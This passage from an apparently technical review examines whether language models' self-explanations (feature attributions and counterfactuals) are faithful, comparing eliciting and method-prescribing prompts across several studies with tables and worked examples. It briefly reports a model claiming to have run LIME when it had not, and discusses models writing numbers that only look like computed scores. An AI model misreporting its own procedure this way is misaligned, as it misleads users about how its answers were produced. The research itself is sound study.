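They computed SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature pushed a prediction up or down, for 250 cases per task. They classed a feature's impact as positive if the correlation between its values and its SHAP values was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise. In a separate prompt, they gave the model the feature's name and asked what impact it would have on the classification. This is the plainest form of eliciting, because the prompt allowed three answers and prescribed no method for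 choosing one.

| Model | Agreement with SHAP | Agreement when also asked for a brief reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Random guessing would give 33%. Asking for a reason raised every model's average score, but not its score on every task. Each task has only 12 to 20 features, so a few lucky answers can noticeably change the result. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models responded to the associations of the feature names. A word like "profit" or "liabilities" is obviously associated with bankruptcy, whether or not the model's predictions follow that association.

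That explanation is plausible, but the prompt encourages such answers. It asks what impact the model thinks a feature "will have on the classification task", without mentioning the model's own predictions or including a case to explain. A model could reasonably interpret this as a question about finance. Its answer could then be correct about what causes bankruptcies and still not match its own SHAP values. The study is good evidence that general statements about features don't describe these models' behaviour, but weaker evidence about explanations of individual answers, which Teofili and colleagues elicited.

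### The score doesn't depend on how the explanation was made

A researcher calculates a deletion score from the model, the records and a ranking, regardless of where the ranking came from. If an eliciting prompt, an instructing prompt and a random draw all put "Nikon D750" first and "Nikon D850" second, the three rankings would get the same score. Validity doesn't depend on the source either, because calculating it requires only the edited records.

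Teofili and colleagues concede in the preprint that their scores "do not reveal how an LLM arrives at its attribution scores".

The tests therefore don't have to change for instructed explanations. Under either prompt, a faithfulness score of 0.20 describes the ranking by measuring how quickly F1 fell when the ranked features were removed. Only the source of the credit or blame differs, because an instructed score reflects both the prescribed method and the model's attempt to carry it out, and the score alone can't separate the two.

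Teofili and colleagues are right that the score of an instructed explanation would measure something different about the model, but it could still measure the same thing about the explanation. Someone who only needs to know whether to trust a ranking can ignore how the model produced it.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another rather than whether its explanations are faithful. They argue that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the model might produce its answers and its explanations through quite different internal processes. When they ran existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the results differed from test to test. They studied prose explanations, but their argument applies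 equally to tables of scores.

Madsen and colleagues describe how such a case could arise. If a model imitates people well enough both when it classifies a text and when it edits one, its counterfactuals will pass the check even if it has no knowledge of itself. In the Nikon case, a language model could have learned from people that model numbers identify cameras. It could then use this to match records and, separately, to write down what people would say mattered.

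*The Probabilities Also Matter* replies that such tests do reveal something about the model's reasoning.

As this 2024 paper points out, if changing part of the input changes the model's output, the output depends on that part in that context. An explanation may or may not reflect this dependence.

The reply is convincing if faithfulness means reflecting what the output depended on. If deleting "D850" changes the answer, that is direct evidence of dependence, and getting it doesn't require examining the model's internals. But Parcalabescu and Frank also require a faithful explanation to match the internal process that led from the input to the answer. Deletion scores can't establish that match for either elicited or instructed explanations.

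### Is there any "native reasoning" in the explanation?

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that self-explanations contain none of the "native reasoning" that Teofili and colleagues want to keep separate from prescribed methods. On his account, a model asked to explain an answer simply runs again, predicting word by word a text that suits the request. It has no access to information about how it produced the answer, so the explanation can't reflect that process. He thinks this is also true when one prompt requests both the answer and the explanation, even though each request may affect the response to the other.

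He calls these explanations "exoplanations" because they lie outside the process they are supposed to describe. They may still help people think critically about an answer, as long as no one mistakes them for reports of how the model produced it.

If this is right, leaving the method open doesn't preserve anything native to the model. The Nikon scores would be new text about the two records, and prescribing a method would only change what kind of text the model wrote.

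But Sarkar's argument proves less than he claims. He counts LIME and SHAP as properly grounded explanations, yet when researchers apply them to language models, both can work purely by changing inputs and observing outputs, without the parameters or internal activity that he elsewhere says a true explanation would refer to. If observed behaviour is enough to ground an explanation, a self-explanation can at least be correct about the same behaviour, and the deletion test is a reasonable way to check whether it is.

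His premise about access is also open to question. When a model explains an answer within the same conversation, it can draw on internal values it computed while reading the question. Madsen and colleagues add that the same parameters produce both the answer and the explanation, so the model could in principle simulate its own decision. But they cite evidence that models are poor at this. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, however, reports that models benefit from knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

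Privileged knowledge could make a self-explanation more accurate without making it a record of the steps that led to the answer, so the phrase "native reasoning" is still unjustified.

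## What is measured when the model is told how to compute its explanation?

When a prompt prescribes a method, it is usually one that a program would normally run. How much of the method a model can carry out in a written reply depends on what the method involves, above all how many times it queries the model.

### Occlusion, Shapley values and LIME

Suppose a program runs occlusion on the Nikon pair. It reads off the model's probability of "no match" for the full pair, then again with each of the four attribute values missing. With invented probabilities, the results might be:

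| Value removed | Probability of "no match" | Score (fall from 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| Model: Nikon D850 (record u) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Model: Nikon D750 (record v) | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Sensor: Full-frame CMOS (record u) | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Sensor: CMOS (record v) | 0.90 | 0.00 |

This takes five queries, one for the full pair and one for each value. Scoring individual words takes many more queries. The camera listings that Teofili and colleagues used average 229 words per record, so a pair has about 458 words and needs about 459 queries. Explaining all 1,100 test pairs in that dataset would take about half a million queries.

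Occlusion can also count the same effect twice. The two model numbers conflict only when both are present, so removing either one removes the conflict. If the probability is 0.50 with both missing, removing them together changes it by 0.40, but their individual occlusion scores add up to 0.65 because each includes the effect of the conflict.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this double counting. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from adding it to every possible set of the other features:

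φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features that doesn't include feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when given only the features in S. The factorials weight each set S by the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering of all the features.

In a small example, both sensors stay in place and the two model numbers are the only features. Adding "Nikon D750" raises the probability from 0.55 to 0.90 when "Nikon D850" is already there, and from 0.50 to 0.60 when it isn't. The average of these increases, 0.35 and 0.10, gives "Nikon D750" a value of 0.225. The same calculation gives "Nikon D850" a value of 0.175. The two values add up to 0.40, which is the total increase from 0.50 to 0.90.

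With all four attribute values as features, the program has to query 2⁴ = 16 subsets. With the words of a camera pair as features, it would have to query 2⁴⁵⁸ subsets, a number with 138 digits. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) notes that the exact calculation becomes infeasible as inputs grow, so in practice programs estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets.

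LIME also works from a sample, and its scores are the coefficients of the regression it fits. Inputs closer to the original get more weight. In the version that *LEMON* (Barlaug, 2021) adapts to record matching, the weight is e^(−2D/Dmax), where D is the number of words removed and Dmax is the most that may be removed. If Dmax is 4, an input missing one word gets a weight of 0.61 and an input missing four gets 0.14.

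The researcher decides how many samples LIME takes. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) used 1,500 for each prompt it explained. Because the samples are random, repeated runs can give different scores. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) mentions this instability as a known weakness.

| Method | Queries for the Nikon pair, by attribute | Queries for a camera pair, by word |
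|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 5 | 459 |
| Exact Shapley values | 16 | 2⁴⁵⁸ |
| LIME | At most 16 different inputs | As many as the researcher chooses, such as 1,500 |

A language model may answer the same input differently on different occasions. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, analyze how this affects Shapley values. A simple program queries the model again every time a subset appears in the calculation, which takes n × 2ⁿ calls, or 64 for the Nikon pair. If one subset gets 0.60 the first time and 0.65 the next, the scores may no longer add up to the total. Storing and reusing each answer makes the scores add up again and cuts the calls to 16, but it also makes the model look more consistent than it is.

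They also tried a shortcut that computes Shapley values within a small window of neighbouring features and leaves the rest in place, much like the calculation with the two model numbers above. In their test, GPT-4.1 mini named the likely disease from lists of four to ten symptoms. Running time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for the full calculation, but roughly linearly when they used a window of three symptoms or removed one symptom at a time. The one-at-a-time scores matched the full Shapley values least consistently. The timings come from only two runs for each number of symptoms, but the growth matches the formulas.

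### What a single reply can't do

All of these methods send the altered input to the model in a new query, without the original. That isn't possible within a single reply, because the instructing prompt for the Nikon pair contains both complete records, and they stay in the model's context while it writes. When the model gets to removing "Nikon D850" and judging again, it can write out the shortened records and a new confidence, but the removed value, its first answer and the request for an explanation can all still influence what it writes. The new confidence is therefore a guess about how the model would have answered a separate prompt with the shortened records.

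The guess may be good, since about three-quarters of the elicited counterfactuals did flip the answer. But occlusion requires more than predicting whether the answer flips. None of the four removals in the example above would change the answer, because the probability of "no match" always stays above 0.5. A model that predicted all its yes-or-no answers perfectly still couldn't rank the four values from those predictions alone. It would have to know how far its confidence falls with each removal, and the confidence a model writes down needn't equal the probability a program measures.

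For a camera pair, the model would have to write 458 such guesses. LIME would also require a regression. A model might get the arithmetic right, but the inputs would still be guesses.

An early experiment suggests that the missing data is a bigger obstacle than the analysis. Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023; *In-Context Explainers*, first titled *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?*) gave GPT-4 real data about a separate classifier. A program made small random changes to an input, ran the classifier on the altered versions, and put 16 of them in the prompt with the classifier's outputs. GPT-4 then ranked the features by importance. When the classifier was a small neural network, GPT-4's rankings were about as faithful as LIME's with the same number of samples.

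Kroeger and colleagues also compared two prompts for GPT-4. One gave a general instruction to think about the question, and the other prescribed a routine of rating each feature from 0 to 100 and inserting it into a running ranking. For logistic regression, whose coefficients show which features matter, the routine improved agreement on the top features by 6.9% and agreement on their exact positions by 16.4%. For text, the routine helped on Yelp reviews but did worse than the general instruction on Amazon and IMDb reviews.

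Presenting the data as changes in the inputs and outputs, so that GPT-4 didn't have to do the subtraction itself, made the explanations more faithful. It may therefore help to do even easy steps for the model.

GPT-4 was explaining another model, so these were not self-explanations. More importantly, a program had already run the removal test, whose results a model has to guess when it answers in a single reply. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could analyse those results reasonably well when it had them.

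### Simulating, imitating and executing the steps

When a prompt tells the model to use occlusion, the model may simulate the steps in text. For the Nikon pair, it would write four shortened pairs, guess its confidence in each, and do four subtractions. The faithfulness score of the resulting explanation depends mainly on how well the model predicts its own behaviour, and also on whether it completes every step and subtracts correctly.

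The model may instead skip the removals and write four numbers that only look like occlusion scores. Models can also use a method's terms without applying the method, as ChatGPT-5 did when it wrote that it had run LIME.

Current models can easily produce explanations in the right form. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?*, asked three commercial language models to explain the predictions of separate credit models. When the prompt included the correct ranking of the features, the language models copied it perfectly in 2,999 of 3,000 replies. When the prompt left out the ranking and the language models had to name the four most important of 24 features, they got between 6% and 23% right on average, compared with 17% for picking at random.

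This task was nearly impossible because the prompt gave one applicant's data, the predicted risk and whether the loan was repaid, which doesn't show how the prediction would change if the data changed. The language models could only rely on general ideas about credit. Two worked examples raised the best average to 52% for logistic regression, which uses the same coefficients for every applicant, but only to 38% for XGBoost, a more complex model built from decision trees.

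But imitation can sometimes produce a faithful explanation. In another experiment, Kroeger and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few inputs with rankings from a post-hoc method, then asked it to produce a ranking for a new input without giving it any altered versions of that input. GPT-4's rankings were about as faithful as those of the method it was imitating, and four examples were enough. The most likely reason is that the rankings for these simple classifiers don't vary much from one input to the next, so a copied pattern is often right.

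The remaining possibility is that the steps are actually executed. Outside code can send the shortened records to the model in fresh queries, as llmSHAP does. A model with tools could in principle do the same by writing a program that sends each shortened pair to a new session. The scores would then be measurements. They would show that the model can set up an occlusion test, but little about whether it can explain its answers without one.

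Telling a model how to compute its explanation doesn't determine whether a study measures self-prediction, imitation or a post-hoc method, and the final scores alone don't show which it measured. The study should at least report whether the model had tools, how many fresh queries were run, and what the model wrote between the answer and the scores.

### Adherence without faithfulness, and the reverse

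Adherence to the procedure and faithfulness can each occur without the other. These are invented cases for the Nikon pair:

| | Faithful scores | Unfaithful scores |
|---|---|---|
| **The steps were carried out** | Code removes each value in turn. The model numbers score highest, and the answer did depend on them. | The model is 99% sure of "no match", and no single removal changes this by more than 0.01. The order of the four scores is mostly noise. |
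| **The steps were skipped** | The model writes high scores for the model numbers because they usually matter. In this case they did. | The model writes the same high scores, but its answer depended on "Full-frame". |

A researcher can check part of the model's adherence by reading whether the reply lists all four removals and subtracts correctly. To check the guessed confidences, the researcher has to send the same shortened records in new sessions and compare the results with the guesses. This takes five queries for the Nikon pair, after which the researcher has the real occlusion scores and no longer needs the model's. The check is therefore useless as an everyday safeguard, but it would be valuable in a study because it distinguishes a model that skips the steps from one that follows them but misjudges its own confidence.

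A procedure can be carried out properly and still give a poor explanation. Barlaug describes why this happens in record matching. If a model is confident that two records don't match, removing one feature will hardly change its output, so every score is close to zero. This matters in practice because most pairs of records don't match.

LIME's linear model also assumes that each feature contributes independently, but features in a matching task interact across the two records. A linear fit that weights the four invented probabilities for the model numbers equally predicts 0.84 for the full pair instead of 0.90, because it can't represent a conflict that exists only when both values are present.

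Barlaug tested how much this matters by asking people to edit a pair of records so that the model's answer would change. For non-matches, they succeeded 15% of the time after seeing a standard LIME explanation and 49% of the time after seeing one from LEMON, his modified method. For matches, the rates were 54% and 64%. This test measures what people learn from an explanation, which isn't quite the same as faithfulness, but people would probably have succeeded more than 15% of the time if the explanation had clearly identified the decisive features.

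A model that follows a prescribed method perfectly will still give a poor explanation if the method is poor. If a researcher prescribes standard LIME for a confident non-match and the explanation scores badly, the problem may be LIME rather than the model. A fair test compares the model's explanation with the output of the same method run in code on the same records.

### Using elicited explanations to guide a search

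LEMON and CERTA avoid the problem with non-matches by doing more than deleting parts of the records. LEMON explains one record at a time while holding the other fixed, and estimates how much closer the pair could come to a match if a feature agreed with the other record. It also uses either single words or larger pieces, depending on how sensitive the model is for that pair.

*Effective Explanations for Entity Resolution Models* (2022) introduced CERTA, which copies values from real records. To explain why the Nikon records don't match, CERTA would look for a third record that the model does match with record v, such as another listing for the D750, and copy that record's values into record u until the model's answer flips. After repeating this with many such records, it scores each attribute by the share of flips in which that attribute had changed. If the "model" field had changed in nine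 out of ten flips, its score would be 0.9.

Each attempt requires a query to a large language model, which costs money. Ellmer reduces the number of attempts by running CERTA, LEMON or Minun only on the features that its three eliciting prompts agree on most. It keeps five words or half of the attributes, then adds more if the selected features account for less than half of the total attribution score.

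The reduction can be very large, because five words have only 32 subsets, however long the record is. CERTA doesn't try every subset, but it also benefits from the smaller search.

The small loss of quality seen with Claude is typical. When Ellmer used CERTA, its faithfulness score differed from CERTA's own by an average of 0.01 across the three language models. Across all the experiments, the full post-hoc methods kept a small but statistically significant advantage. Teofili and colleagues also compare how many tokens the language model processes. In the body of the paper, they report that Ellmer uses one to two orders of magnitude fewer tokens than the full methods (a tenth to a hundredth as many), but in the abstract they claim a saving of only "up to an order of magnitude". Plain self-explanations use by far the fewest tokens.

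Ellmer also seems to correct a weakness in the explanations it starts from. Claude's zero-shot and chain-of-thought attributions scored almost 0.5 lower on faithfulness when its answer was wrong, while Ellmer's showed almost no difference. The size of that gap is hard to interpret because F1 behaves strangely when all the original answers were wrong.

To be useful here, an elicited explanation only has to put the important features somewhere on the shortlist, because the search can then work out their order. This is much easier than ranking the features faithfully, which explains how mediocre self-explanations can lead to good final results. But if the answer depended on "Full-frame" and none of the three prompts elicits it, the search won't test it unless the check on the total score happens to bring it back in.

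Ellmer puts the procedure in the code and never tells the model how to compute a score. For someone who wants reliable explanations at a reasonable price, this looks better than writing the procedure into the prompt, where the model's output can only be a guess at the results.

### Training on the results of a procedure

A procedure can also influence explanations through training. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* used occlusion to produce training examples for two open models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B. A program replaced the words of a text with "[REDACTED]" one at a time and found the word whose replacement most reduced the probability of the model's own prediction. In "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate". The program then used it to build the explanation the model should have given.

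The training target for an attribution was the most important word. For a redaction, it was the text with that word blacked out, and for a counterfactual, it was the text with that word replaced by another, such as "love". The researchers trained the models on 50,000 of these examples, mixed with 10,000 from the models' original instruction training so that they wouldn't forget how to do other tasks. After training, the prompt only had to ask for the most important word, without mentioning occlusion.

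These are some of the results for the 13B model. Each figure is the share of one-word explanations for which the researchers' corresponding edit to the text changed the prediction.

| Explanation | Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Sentiment of tweets | 0.140 | 0.255 |
| Redaction | Sentiment of tweets | 0.110 | 0.204 |
| Counterfactual | Sentiment of tweets | 0.303 | 0.595 |
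| Counterfactual | News topics | 0.049 | 0.417 |
| Counterfactual | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.243 | 0.192 |

Across both models, the scores rose in 15 of 18 combinations of task and explanation type. Training on the correct answers to the tasks, without explanations, did not have this effect. The gains partly carried over to longer explanations. When the 7B model could name any number of words, its attribution score on tweets rose from 0.216 to 0.451, although its counterfactual score fell slightly.

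Most of the scores are still low, as were those of the training examples. On tweets, the words that occlusion selected changed the 13B model's prediction only 30% of the time. Occlusion may still have picked the right words, because often no single word is enough to change a prediction, and then any one-word explanation fails the test.

The trained models have learned to produce the kind of word that occlusion would have picked, without performing occlusion when they answer. This is closer to imitation than to execution, but the training examples came from each model's own behaviour, so each model is at least imitating facts about itself.

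This complicates the idea of a default explanation. The prompt used after training is an eliciting prompt, since it names the type of explanation and leaves the method open. The model now produces this explanation by default, but an outside procedure has shaped it, possibly more than an instruction in the prompt would have, because a model can ignore an instruction but not its training. Ordinary chatbots presumably learned their way of explaining from training too, mostly on text in which people explain themselves. If their explanations still count as native, explanations learned from occlusion seem to count too.

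## Do results change when the steps are prescribed?

Three studies have asked models for counterfactuals with and without prescribed steps, using the same inputs. Two used rationale-guided prompting, and the third used a longer procedure in which the model had to predict its own answers. None made the comparison for feature attributions, so the results may not apply to explanations given as tables of scores.

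### Rationale-guided prompting on ten models

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* covers ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and sentence pairs from the e-SNLI dataset by whether one sentence follows from the other.

The researchers compared three prompts. The plain prompt gave the model a text with its predicted label and asked for minimal changes that would lead to the opposite label. The chat-history prompt made this request in the same conversation as the classification. The rationale-guided prompt first asked the model to list the words that had caused the label, then to write a counterfactual that changed only a minimal set of those words.

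The plain prompt already contains a hint about method, because it defines a counterfactual as an edit that changes the words crucial for the classification. The rationale-guided prompt makes finding those words a separate step, but it also prohibits the model from changing anything else. Any difference in the results could come from the extra step or the restriction.

The plain and rationale-guided prompts also refer to what "the classifier" would predict, without telling the model that it was the classifier. Only the chat-history prompt includes the model's own answer.

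Besides the flip rate, the researchers measured how close each edited text was to the original:

closeness = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

They also introduced a measure of overlap with human evidence, which they call Evidence-Supported Modification Precision. Both datasets come with passages that people marked as the reasons for the correct label. The measure is the share of the model's edits that fall inside those passages:

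overlap = edits inside marked passages / all edits

Suppose a review reads "The film was slow, and the ending made no sense", and annotators marked "slow" and "made no sense". If the model changes "slow" to "gripping", "no" to "perfect" and "film" to "movie", two of its three edits are inside the marked passages, so the overlap is 0.67.

These are the averages over the ten models, calculated from the appendix:

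| Task | Prompt | Flip rate | Closeness | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Plain | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| | Chat history | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| | Rationale-guided | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| e-SNLI | Plain | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| | Chat history | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| | Rationale-guided | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

Rationale guidance didn't consistently improve faithfulness, as the researchers say in the abstract. In the body of the paper, they conclude that it lowers faithfulness, which the results don't support. Compared with the plain prompt, rationale guidance raised the average flip rate by about one point on each task and did better in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It did worse than the chat-history prompt in 13 of the 20, but that baseline is less suitable because the two prompts also differ in whether they include the model's earlier answer.

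The averages hide large differences between models. Each cell gives the flip rates in per cent for the plain, chat-history and rationale-guided prompts, in that order.

| Model | Film reviews | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0 / 6.0 / 3.5 | 22.4 / 26.1 / 10.8 |
| Llama 3B | 43.7 / 47.7 / 46.2 | 20.7 / 24.8 / 24.8 |
| Llama 8B | 79.9 / 96.5 / 93.5 | 64.8 / 61.2 / 64.3 |
| Llama 70B | 82.4 / 96.0 / 89.4 | 87.2 / 90.9 / 87.3 |
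| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6 / 9.0 / 11.6 | 52.8 / 46.0 / 55.4 |
| Qwen 3B | 21.6 / 28.1 / 28.6 | 55.4 / 65.4 / 71.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8 / 75.4 / 80.9 | 80.0 / 87.1 / 85.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 80.9 / 85.9 / 73.9 | 84.4 / 91.7 / 83.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0 / 93.5 / 82.4 | 94.7 / 96.1 / 90.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0 / 84.9 / 82.9 | 93.7 / 95.2 / 92.0 |

The three largest Qwen models did worse with rationale guidance than with the plain prompt on both tasks, by an average of about six points. The guidance helped Qwen 3B and 7B on both tasks, though, and Llama 70B did no worse with it, so model size alone doesn't explain the losses.

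Model size matters far more to the flip rate than the choice of prompt does. The researchers estimate that the rate rises 12 points with each doubling in model size.

The e-SNLI results deserve somewhat less weight because the prompt seems to reverse the two sentences. The example in the appendix asks whether "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field" follows from "An animal is running outside", and gives the answer as yes, when only the reverse is true. The flip rate is still valid despite such a mistake because it compares the model with itself, but the human evidence is for the task with the sentences in the correct order.

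### Telling a real difference from chance

An average change of one point could mean that the prescribed steps did nothing, or that gains for some models cancelled out losses for others. To find out, a researcher needs to know how often two prompts led to different results on the same input. Suppose an eliciting and an instructing prompt gave these invented results on 500 inputs:

| | Instructed edit flips the answer | Instructed edit doesn't |
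|---|---|---|
| **Elicited edit flips the answer** | 300 | 80 |
| **Elicited edit doesn't** | 50 | 70 |

The flip rate is 380/500, or 76%, for the eliciting prompt and 350/500, or 70%, for the instructing prompt. The 370 inputs that had the same result under both prompts don't help to decide which prompt is better. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the other 130:

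statistic = (80 − 50)² / (80 + 50) = 6.9

If the prompts were equally good, each of the 130 inputs would be equally likely to favour either one. The statistic would then exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and 6.63 only 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap this large. A test that treated the two rates as unpaired samples would give a statistic of 4.6, which is weaker evidence.

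*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* reports only totals, but for film reviews these are enough to calculate the statistic's minimum. Every flip rate for that task matches a whole number of successes out of 199, so there were evidently 199 reviews. Qwen 72B flipped its answer on 187 of them with the plain prompt (12 failures) and on 165 with rationale guidance (34 failures). The statistic is smallest if no review was a failure under both prompts, because the results then differ on as many reviews as possible, 46. That minimum is 22²/46, or 10.5.

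For Llama 8B, the number of flips rose from 159 to 186, and the same calculation gives at least 13.8. Chance would rarely produce a value as high as either model's, even among 20 comparisons. Switching from the plain to the rationale-guided prompt therefore had a real effect on film reviews, helping one model and harming another.

### The same prescription on harder tasks

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, had already tried a similar prescription on seven open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their unconstrained prompt asked only for a revised input that would produce a given answer. Their rationale-based prompt prescribed the same two steps as rationale guidance.

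They used six datasets: hypothetical decisions about individuals, incomes from census records, financial tweets, film reviews, pairs of sentences, and school mathematics problems. Their measure of validity is stricter than a flip rate because the edited input has to produce the specific answer named in the prompt. Turning a "bullish" tweet into a "neutral" one doesn't count if the target was "bearish".

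At temperature 0, validity was lower with the rationale-based prompt in 30 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset. This count is weaker evidence that prescribing steps does harm than it appears, because it gives a one-point fall the same weight as a thirty-point fall, and some combinations contain almost no data. With the unconstrained prompt, for example, Gemma 9B produced a usable counterfactual for only one of the 500 sampled census records (0.2%).

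At least one large gain is also doubtful. In the preprint, the validity of Mistral 24B on mathematics problems rises from 0% to 74% with the rationale-based prompt. When the researchers repeated the test at temperature 0.5, validity was only 1%. A neighbouring column, for tests in the original conversation, shows 67%, which is close to the original 74%. The first table may have the two columns swapped.

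The mathematics problems are a questionable test of self-explanation. In one example, Llama 70B had correctly calculated that a box of treats weighed 16 pounds, and the researchers asked it for a version of the problem with the answer 25. The model changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. In a new session, it answered 26. Changing the weight to 3.5 pounds would have worked, but finding that number meant working backwards from 25, which has little to do with explaining why the model answered 16.

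The preprint's account of model size also conflicts with its own table. According to the text, smaller models generally produce valid counterfactuals at a higher rate than larger ones. These are the results with the unconstrained prompt for the two decision-making datasets:

| Family | Hypothetical decisions, smaller / larger model | Census incomes, smaller / larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (8B / 70B) | 33% / 90% | 6% / 67% |
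| Gemma (9B / 27B) | 37% / 84% | 0% / 100% |
| Mistral (7B / 24B) | 86% / 84% | 68% / 53% |

The larger Llama and Gemma models do far better than the smaller ones, which agrees with the effect of size in the ten-model study. Only in the Mistral family does the smaller model do better.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' published version, from the language-processing conference EMNLP, keeps the preprint's general conclusion that models sometimes struggle to produce counterfactuals, and that when they do produce them, their later predictions often don't match. Its abstract doesn't mention any effect of the rationale-based prompt.

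In their results, validity also depended heavily on whether the model was tested in a new session. On the census records, Llama 70B's validity was 67% in a new session but 99% when the original answer and the request for a counterfactual were still in the conversation. For Mistral 24B, the figures were 53% and 99%. On the hypothetical decisions, however, keeping the conversation lowered Llama 70B's validity from 90% to 77%. If a study of prompts tested one arm in the original conversation and the other in a new session, that difference could easily have a larger effect than the steps.

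### Smaller edits flip fewer answers

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* argues that rationale guidance pushes a model towards words that look like evidence, so its edits reflect the structure of the prompt rather than what drove its decision. If this is right, it supports the idea that prescribing steps replaces the model's own way of explaining.

But a simpler explanation is that rationale guidance tends to make edits smaller, and smaller edits may flip fewer answers regardless of how the model chose the edits. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues adopted their rationale-based prompt to keep edits minimal.

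Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured how much validity falls when a prompt asks for small edits. They built three simple datasets that contain every possible combination of a few features. One consists of 1,600 houses, each with a floor area and a number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and the model was asked whether each house cost more than $1,500,000. Once the researchers had the model's answer for every house, they could look up whether an edit would flip the answer and which house with the opposite answer was nearest.

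They measured the size of an edit with Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results over all features. For example, if area has a range of 9,500 square feet, cutting a house from 10,000 to 9,500 square feet changes its area by 500/9,500, or about 0.05 of the range. If the other three of four features stay the same, the distance is about 0.013. The excess distance is how much further a valid edit went than necessary.

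The unconstrained prompt only asked for a revision that would change the answer. The minimal prompt asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to calculate the distance. Neither told the model how to search for one. These are the averages over seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Dataset | Validity, unconstrained | Validity, minimal | Excess distance, unconstrained | Excess distance, minimal |
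|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 20% | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 0.36 | 0.02 |

The high validity with the unconstrained prompt is weak evidence that models know how they make decisions. When o3 had to edit a house so that it would count as expensive, it returned the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. An edit that extreme is almost certain to change the answer, whatever the model knows. When the prompt required small edits, most were too small to change the answer.

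Mayne and colleagues found far larger losses than rationale guidance caused, without prescribing a search procedure. A lower flip rate is therefore poor evidence of an imposed structure if the edits have also become smaller. This doesn't prove that edit size explains the losses in the other studies, since changing a number in a table is different from changing a word in a review.

The appendix to the ten-model study allows a rough check. Rationale guidance produced smaller edits than the plain prompt in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and larger edits in the other 5. The flip rate fell in 9 of the 15 cases with smaller edits and in none of the 5 with larger edits.

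Qwen 72B is especially informative, because on film reviews it did much the same thing when the prompt only preserved the chat history:

| Prompt | Closeness | Flip rate | Overlap with human evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.78 | 94.0% | 0.54 |
| Chat history | 0.87 | 84.9% | 0.61 |
| Rationale-guided | 0.89 | 82.9% | 0.60 |

When the model wasn't told to find the important words first, it made smaller edits, flipped fewer answers and stayed closer to the human evidence. The prescribed steps can't have caused these changes in the chat-history condition, and they may not have been the main cause under rationale guidance either.

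The increase in overlap has a similarly mundane explanation. Overlap measures precision, so it can rise simply because a model makes fewer stray edits. In the invented review above, not changing "film" to "movie" would raise the overlap from 0.67 to 1, although the model would still have chosen the same two important words.

Edit size doesn't fully explain the changes in flip rate, though. With rationale guidance, Llama 8B made much smaller edits to film reviews (closeness rose from 0.70 to 0.86), yet its flip rate rose by almost 14 points. Naming the words before editing may have helped it find the ones that mattered. But its flip rate rose even more with the chat-history prompt, which prescribed no steps, so the plain prompt may work poorly for this model.

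Qwen 32B's results on film reviews support the researchers' reading better. Its flip rate stayed above 93% with the chat history and fell to 82% only with rationale guidance. But its edits were also smallest under that prompt, so this case doesn't separate the two explanations either.

The two explanations make different predictions about edits of equal size. If the prompt's structure causes the difference, rationale-guided edits should flip fewer answers than plain edits that change the same number of words. If edit size causes it, both kinds of edits should flip answers at the same rate. A researcher with the individual counterfactuals could test this by matching them on size, or by setting the same limit on edits in both prompts.

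Comparing average edit sizes isn't enough, especially in studies that calculate them only for valid counterfactuals. If a prompt fails on all the difficult inputs, its average covers only the easy ones. In the invented example with 500 inputs, the fair comparison would use the 300 that flipped under both prompts.

### A six-step procedure with the same demand for small edits

Mayne and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids much of this problem. They gave DeepSeek-R1 70B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it replies, the minimal prompt for house prices with and without a six-step procedure. Both versions asked for the smallest edit that would change the answer, defined distance in the same way, and allowed the model to change any feature.

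The procedure told the model to:

1. propose a revised house;
2. imagine seeing it in a new context and predict its own answer;
3. check whether that answer differs from the original one;
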